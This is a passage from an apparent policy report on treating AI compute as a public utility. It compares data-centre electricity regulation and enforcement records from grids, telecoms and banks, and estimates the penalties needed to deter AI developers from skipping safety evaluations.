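| Proposal | Equal access | Price rules | Safety duties |
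|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Yes | Possible | Not the main aim |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | Published prices | None proposed |
| Heim and colleagues | No | No | Records, verification, restricted access |
| Egan and Heim | No | No | Identity checks and reports on high-risk customers |

Critics doubt that the utility model suits such a varied product. Christopher Yoo, another law professor, argued in *Is There a Role for Common Carriage in an Internet-Based World?* (2013) that equal-service rules are hard to apply when products differ in quality or in how they connect to other systems. Despite its title, Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored article by an investor at National Grid Partners, warns that heavy regulation could slow a fast-changing industry. It also notes that AI still has room for smaller competitors, whereas electricity networks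 tended towards monopoly.

Some American states have tried to treat search engines or social media as common carriers. Nie and colleagues think the cloud is a better candidate because computing power, unlike those services, does not vary with each user's preferences. Their argument is reasonable for a start-up renting a few standard chips. It is weaker for frontier developers, which negotiate for huge clusters with particular chips, networks and delivery dates. A standard tariff would fit these developers worst, and their models most need testing.

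### Developers that supply themselves

Some of the most important developers would not be customers. According to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities used for cloud computing and AI. Google can train a model on its own chips in its own buildings and offer it to the public without renting compute. A factory that generates electricity only for itself is not usually a public utility, and a law regulating the sale of compute would probably not cover Google's internal use for the same reason.

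Congress could force these companies to separate their data centres from their AI divisions, which would then have to buy compute under the tariff like everyone else. Congress tried something similar with railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced or owned. Railways that owned coal mines had a reason to favour their own coal. But in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only held shares. A separation rule for AI would therefore need to cover subsidiaries and shareholdings. It would also face fierce opposition, because it would break up some of the world's largest companies.

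A simpler law would apply the safety duty to anyone who trains or runs a model above the threshold, whether they rent the chips or own them. This law would bind Google without a utility tariff. The tariff would serve as a second check on developers that rent.

Electricity supply is another point of control, since most developers that own their chips still buy power from a utility. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, a 20-megawatt site could run about 13,000 H100s, which would take about eight and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations at the 34 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. A 100-megawatt site would take about 51 days. A rule for electricity customers of that size would cover nearly every site able to train a frontier model quickly, along with many data centres that do nothing dangerous.

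### What electricity regulators require of data centres

State regulators have recently written special terms for data centres because they fear that a utility will spend heavily on power stations and lines for one that never opens, leaving households to pay. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the large data centres announced for 2026 might not materialise.

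In November 2025 Virginia created a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. They must sign contracts for at least 14 years and provide millions of dollars in collateral for each megawatt. They must also pay at least 85 per cent of the contracted cost of power lines and 60 per cent of the cost of generation, even if they use less.

Idaho has gone further. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) describes a law under which a new customer above 50 megawatts can get electricity only through a contract that the state commission has approved. The contract must pass a "no harm" test and make the customer pay for everything the utility would not otherwise have built. The test concerns financial harm, but the procedure is close to what a safety regulator would want, with a size threshold, a decision made outside the utility and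 no service without approval.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted similar principles in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump announced in March 2026. They promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres needed, whether or not they used the electricity. Klaus and MacCarthy note that only parts of the pledge had become binding, and only in some states.

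The House of Representatives then passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill covered customers of 100 megawatts or more, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). It required state regulators to consider new standards and finish their review within two years, but not to adopt the standards. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, blocked quick passage on 17 September because he wanted binding rules, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

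Congress soon passed a stronger law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Covered data centres must pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, and utilities must obtain financial guarantees before building for them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). FERC has 90 days to propose detailed rules. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under the old policy.

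| Measure | Customers covered | Main condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's large-user class | 25 megawatts or more | Minimum payments, 14-year contract, collateral | Adopted |
| Idaho House Bill 911 | New users above 50 megawatts | Approved contract, "no harm" test, financial security | Law |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies that signed | Pay for power and upgrades | Voluntary |
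| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 megawatts or more | States consider cost standards | Stalled in the Senate |
| BAAJA | Large data centres | Pay assigned transmission costs, give guarantees | Law; detailed rules to come |

The conditions in these measures concern money and the power supply, the traditional concerns of electricity regulation, and none depends on what a data centre's models can do. Even the *Section by Section for Power for the People Act*, a summary from Representative Paul Tonko's office of a bill that would let grid operators refuse new data centres, lists only reliability and affordability as grounds for refusal.

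The measures do show that legislators will single out data centres when enough voters are angry. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) reports that the original version of BAAJA explicitly let states treat them less favourably than other large industrial customers. An industry official called some of the terms an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment". If Congress can write an exception to equal treatment to address electricity costs, it can also do so for model safety.

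The new payment terms could also make the threat of a safety cut-off more credible. Under older arrangements, disconnecting a large data centre might have left other customers to pay for its power lines, so a regulator would have hesitated. Under BAAJA, a data centre that stops buying power may still owe its share of the grid costs. A safety law would have to specify that this also applies when a regulator orders the disconnection.

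But tougher terms for using the grid give developers a reason to leave it. Kircher and Cha (2026) warn in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that data centres may burn gas in their own turbines, and that nothing in BAAJA would prevent this. Neither a compute tariff nor an electricity tariff would bind a developer that had its own chips and its own power station.

Companies may also escape the rules through definitions. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed an amendment exempting data centres that mainly provide internet access or other communications services from some of the grid charges. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, quotes an analysis by the environmental group Earthjustice, which says the wording could cover all cloud services and the data centres that run chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Earthjustice says the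 effect is uncertain. The House has not yet voted on the amendment.

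## How well utility rules have been enforced

American electricity companies have had to follow reliability rules since 2007, and telephone companies and banks must check who their customers are. How regulators have enforced these rules gives some idea of how often they would catch a developer that broke a safety condition, and how large a penalty would deter violations.

### Grid rules before and after the 2003 blackout

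On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees. The lines belonged to FirstEnergy, the company that later paid for House Bill 6. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. A joint American and Canadian task force estimated that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

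The task force also found that FirstEnergy had broken several standards of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body founded after a 1965 blackout. The standards were voluntary, so NERC could not fine the company.

Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC's *Five-Year Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessment Report* (2024) describes a system in which one organisation writes and enforces the standards, while FERC, the federal electricity regulator, approves them and oversees the organisation's work. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own and run the grid, and by law it is not a government agency. FERC chose NERC for the job in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding the following year. Each violation can now cost a company more than $1.5 million a day.

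### How NERC learns of violations

Six regional bodies do most of NERC's monitoring through scheduled audits and spot checks. NERC also expects companies to report their own violations within three months of discovering them, according to Reed Smith's *NERC’s enforcement power* (2019), and a company that delays may pay a higher penalty.

NERC's *Supplemental Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024) says that companies had reported about 85 per cent of known violations themselves since 2020, and had fixed 43 per cent before reporting them. NERC treated 4,884 cases, or 74 per cent of those it closed, as "compliance exceptions", which pose minimal risk and carry no fine. These figures imply about 6,600 closed cases in just under five years.

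NERC began by fining companies for every violation and later concentrated on the most serious risks. Even so, a minimal-risk case took more than 16 months on average to close. FERC's staff had asked NERC to withdraw only 13 of the 4,884 exceptions, so NERC's president suggested checking perhaps one in ten, and later one in 25. Regulators already sample another category of lesser violations, where they reviewed 32 of 173, according to McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*.

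Companies may self-report more violations because they are breaking more rules or because they are getting better at finding their mistakes. In the western region, self-reports under the cybersecurity standards rose by 50 per cent in four years, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). The update lists stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards among the possible reasons. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations nationally in 2025.

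AI developers would probably report their own violations less often than power companies do. A power company that admits to installing a software patch late usually pays no fine, but a developer that admits to skipping an evaluation might have to withdraw a product.

### The Duke Energy penalty

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards over four years. It withheld the company's name to avoid helping hackers, but *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. NERC blamed a lack of management engagement and said the violations together posed a serious risk to the grid, although none had caused a power cut. According to CIO Dive, Duke had reported most of the violations itself.

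In 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) agreed to pay $2.7 million, the previous record for a security penalty. Sobczak and Behr report that PG&E had left sensitive information about the grid on the public internet for ten weeks. The company learned of the mistake from an outside security researcher, not from an audit.

Duke's $10 million penalty was about $79,000 per violation. The company's 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, so it took in the amount of the fine in less than four hours. It also had to pay for a new central compliance department and annual drills, which may have cost more than the fine. Public Citizen's *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty* called on FERC to make NERC disclose the utility's name. Withholding the name had a real security purpose, but it also spared Duke much of the reputational damage that might have deterred other utilities.

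### Whether the grid became more reliable

NERC (2025) reported in a summary of its 2025 review that transmission failures were becoming shorter and less severe, and that companies were restoring power faster. But power stations were unavailable because of breakdowns 9.2 per cent of the time in 2025, by NERC's weighted measure, compared with a historical rate that rarely exceeded 8 per cent, according to Utility Dive.

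These trends do not isolate the effect of the rules. Companies also bought better equipment after 2003, and coal plants grew older. The standards apply nationwide, so there is no similar group of companies without them for comparison.

Voluntary advice appears not to have been enough in Texas. After a freeze in 2011, FERC and NERC recommended that power companies protect their equipment from cold. In February 2021, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Binding cold-weather standards followed in 2023. The disaster shows that many companies had not followed the advice, but it is not evidence of how many would have obeyed a rule.

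Audits measure compliance better than they measure harm. FERC's staff found in 2025 that most of the cybersecurity procedures they examined met the standards, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), but a company with compliant procedures can still suffer an attack. In 2024 FERC told NERC to track its own performance. The measures NERC (2025) described include how quickly it acts on a new risk and how often its members approve a draft standard. A compute regulator could score well on similar measures without preventing any accidents.

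### A supplier too essential to close

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. A badly welded seam had failed after more than 50 years in the ground.

The California Public Utilities Commission penalised PG&E $1.6 billion in April 2015. Of this, shareholders had to spend $850 million on gas safety, refund $400 million to customers and pay the state a $300 million fine. A federal jury convicted the company of six crimes the following year, including obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, and put it on probation for five years.

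PG&E was still on probation in November 2018 when a worn hook on an old transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, again the maximum.

Lawsuits cost PG&E far more. It entered bankruptcy in January 2019 and agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims, about half of it in shares. It still kept its power lines running, and the same company emerged from bankruptcy in July 2020. When its probation ended in 2022, the federal judge overseeing it called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

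The commission could not disconnect PG&E without disconnecting its customers. A bigger fine might have left the company less money for repairs, or raised its borrowing costs and eventually customers' bills. California has since tried to make the threat of closure more believable. In 2020 the commission adopted a six-step process that can end with PG&E losing its licence, and the legislature authorised a non-profit company to take over the network if that happened. The commission put PG&E on the first step in 2021 for failing to clear trees from its most dangerous lines, and took it off in 2022.

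### Cutting off a user instead of an operator

Suspending one user of a public computer does much less damage than closing the computer. Even the largest project on Isambard-AI uses only about 3 per cent of the machine, and if the University of Bristol, which operates it, suspended that project, other applicants would gladly use the hours. Closing Isambard-AI to punish the university would stop every project on it, including those that had followed the rules. A user therefore has more reason to believe a threat of suspension than the university has to believe a threat of closure.

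A frontier developer that rents its chips is in a stronger position to resist a cutoff. Hospitals, banks and millions of individuals may rely on its models, and cutting off all its compute would also hurt them. The provider may also depend on the developer for revenue. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, more than half of Oracle's contracted future revenue at the time. Such a provider would be very reluctant to suspend its customer unless the law forced it to.

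A regulator could narrow the sanction by stopping new training runs while existing models kept working, or by withdrawing an untested model and letting the developer go back to the previous version. Customers would lose some quality but not the whole service. Going back would work only if the previous version was safe and the developer had kept it ready to run.

### Telephone companies and illegal robocalls

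American telephone companies must follow a rule similar to the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that AI researchers propose for compute. Since 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required companies that put calls on the network to know their customers and take effective steps to prevent those customers from making illegal calls. Many illegal calls are robocalls, which play a recorded message to thousands or millions of people.

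Fining the callers had achieved little. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in fines for robocalls and related offences since 2015 and collected $6,790. The Federal Trade Commission, which also pursues illegal callers, had done better, collecting $121 million of the $1.5 billion courts had awarded it since 2004, or about 8 per cent. Many offenders were small operations with few assets or were based abroad. The FCC also has to ask the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines.

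Penalties are easier to collect from a telephone company with an established business. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom had carried the calls and vouched that the caller had the right to use the displayed number, without properly checking. It agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

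The FCC's strongest sanction is to remove a telephone company from the network. Telephone companies must describe their precautions against illegal calls in a public database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there. The FCC first removed a company in 2022, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 at once. Most had filed defective paperwork, so the number removed is a poor guide to how many illegal calls they had carried. Owners of removed companies could also try to return under another name.

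Blocking has sometimes reduced harm directly. In July 2022 the FCC ordered telephone companies to stop carrying calls from a group that sold fake car warranties. It later reported that calls of this kind had fallen by 99 per cent. But the call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 53 billion robocalls of all kinds in 2024, slightly more than in 2021. That total includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, which may mean that people are getting fewer scam calls or that they have stopped complaining about them.

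### Banks and the TD Bank case

Banks have been checking customers for much longer. American law has required them to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and they must also report suspicious activity. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break these rules and to launder money.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Executives had tightly limited compliance spending while the bank grew. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The leader of one network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

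The bank paid about $3.1 billion in total, roughly five months of its parent company's 2023 profits. It also had to accept outside monitors. A federal regulator barred its two American banking subsidiaries from growing beyond $434 billion in combined assets. Closing the subsidiaries would have disrupted millions of innocent customers, while the cap let those customers keep their accounts. A similar sanction for AI would limit an offending developer to the compute it already used, which would hurt a company in a fast-growing industry without shutting down its products.

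TD's failures continued for more than six years, even though banking is one of the most closely supervised industries. The bank had compliance staff, written policies and regular audits throughout.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, but little is known about how far such reporting reduces crime. In a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4 per cent of reports. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered money. Some reports are useful later without any visible follow-up, and nobody knows how much more laundering there would be without the banks' checks. Similarly, the number of customers checked by compute providers would be poor evidence that a rule was making AI safer.

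### When the government owns the plant

PG&E, Lingo and TD are private companies, whereas a public computer belongs to the government or depends on government funding. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public bodies broke environmental rules more often than similar private companies. The study compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water suppliers under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, controlling for size, previous violations, local incomes and other factors.

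| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air-pollution violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air-pollution violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air-pollution violation | 1% less likely | No |
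| Fine after an air-pollution violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a 20 per cent increase is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility covered by the air-pollution data, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water suppliers, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

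The largest gap in compliance is in testing and reporting, and it is the most relevant to compute because an evaluation condition is also a duty to test and report. Water quality depends partly on the river or well a utility draws from, but failures to test and report are mostly management's fault.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can often recover the cost of compliance through its prices, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a public body takes money from the same taxpayers the regulator is meant to protect. The regulator can hardly close a public body, and may see its managers as colleagues. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the harm its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered fish, then obtained an exemption from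 Congress.

A British minister who had promised to expand public compute twentyfold would face similar pressures. If UKRI reported that a project on Isambard-AI had skipped an evaluation, it would embarrass the department that paid for the machine and the University of Bristol, which ran it. A fine on the university would come out of a budget that UKRI helps to fund. UKRI would probably prefer to settle the matter quietly.

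### Whether a separate inspector would help

The environmental evidence suggests that giving enforcement to an inspector with no stake in the machine would not be enough. Federal and state environmental agencies were already separate from the plants and hospitals they inspected, and they still fined public ones less often than private ones.

An inspector also needs legal power over the government. When Ohio tried to fine the US Energy Department over hazardous waste at a uranium plant, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the department was immune from fines for past violations. Congress removed that immunity for hazardous waste later that year. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created in 1988 to check safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites, is independent but can only make recommendations. The department also owns some of the most powerful public computers in the United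 States, and an AI inspector with powers as weak as the board's would depend on the department's cooperation.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge an evaluation, but it is part of the government department that funds the AI Research Resource. An inspector modeled on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) would be more independent, because NERC is outside government and is funded by charges on electricity users. But the industry votes on NERC's draft standards before they go to its board, and a similar vote could let AI developers weaken a test. An inspector could be funded the way NERC is, while independent experts set its tests.

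The sanction should then fall on the project that broke the rule. An inspector who can freeze one user's account does not have to fine taxpayers or close a national facility. Konisky and Teodoro's evidence on fines would matter less, because most users are not part of the government and their loss of computer time does the public little harm. When the operator is at fault, the inspector could publish the findings or require the university to replace the manager responsible. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests that helping public bodies comply may also work.

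### How large a penalty would have to be

The grid figures allow a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a developer is caught if it does not report itself. Of every 100 known violations, companies reported about 85 themselves and others found about 15. Nobody knows how many violations stayed hidden. If companies report half of all their violations, there were about 170 in total, and others found 15 of the 85 that companies did not report, which puts *p* at about 18 per cent.

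The answer depends heavily on that assumption. If companies report only a quarter of their violations, *p* falls to about 6 per cent, and if they report four-fifths, it rises to about 70 per cent. Most grid violations are oversights, and a developer that deliberately hid a breach would be harder to catch, so 18 per cent may be too high.

Duke's penalty of $79,000 per violation is about £61,000 at $1.30 to the pound. Under the compliance condition *p* × *L* ≥ *g*, an 18 per cent chance of paying that penalty deters only cheating that gains a developer less than about £11,000. Deterring a start-up that would save £250,000 by skipping an evaluation would require a penalty of about £1.4 million, or £4.2 million if the chance of paying it were 6 per cent.

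If an evaluation would delay a frontier developer's new model by 30 days at £10 million a day, avoiding it would save the developer £300 million. To deter this, the penalty would have to be about £1.7 billion at the 18 per cent detection rate and £5 billion at 6 per cent. TD's penalty, about £2.4 billion, falls between the two. If the regulator instead suspended the model, and the developer lost £10 million a day, the suspension would have to last about 170 days at the 18 per cent rate. It would have to last about 11 months if developers expected the regulator to act on only half the breaches it found. After what happened with PG&E, a developer with a popular model might doubt that any regulator would keep a suspension in place that long.

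Smaller penalties could deter violations if detection were more likely. A provider that required a certificate before running a developer's model would notice immediately if it was missing. The developer could still fake the result, so an inspector could retest a random quarter of the models. If a retest always exposed a fake, the penalty for a start-up would need to be only £1 million. At £250,000 each, the retests would cost an average of £62,500 for every model covered by the rule.

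A start-up might not have £1 million when the inspector tried to collect it. The operator could require a guarantee from a bank or insurer before granting access, just as Virginia requires data centres to post collateral. At a premium of 2 per cent, the guarantee would cost the start-up £20,000 a year.

Frontier models are few enough that an inspector could retest all of them. If the retests caught 80 per cent of faked results, a penalty of £375 million or a suspension of about 38 days would be enough to deter a developer from faking a result to avoid the 30-day delay.
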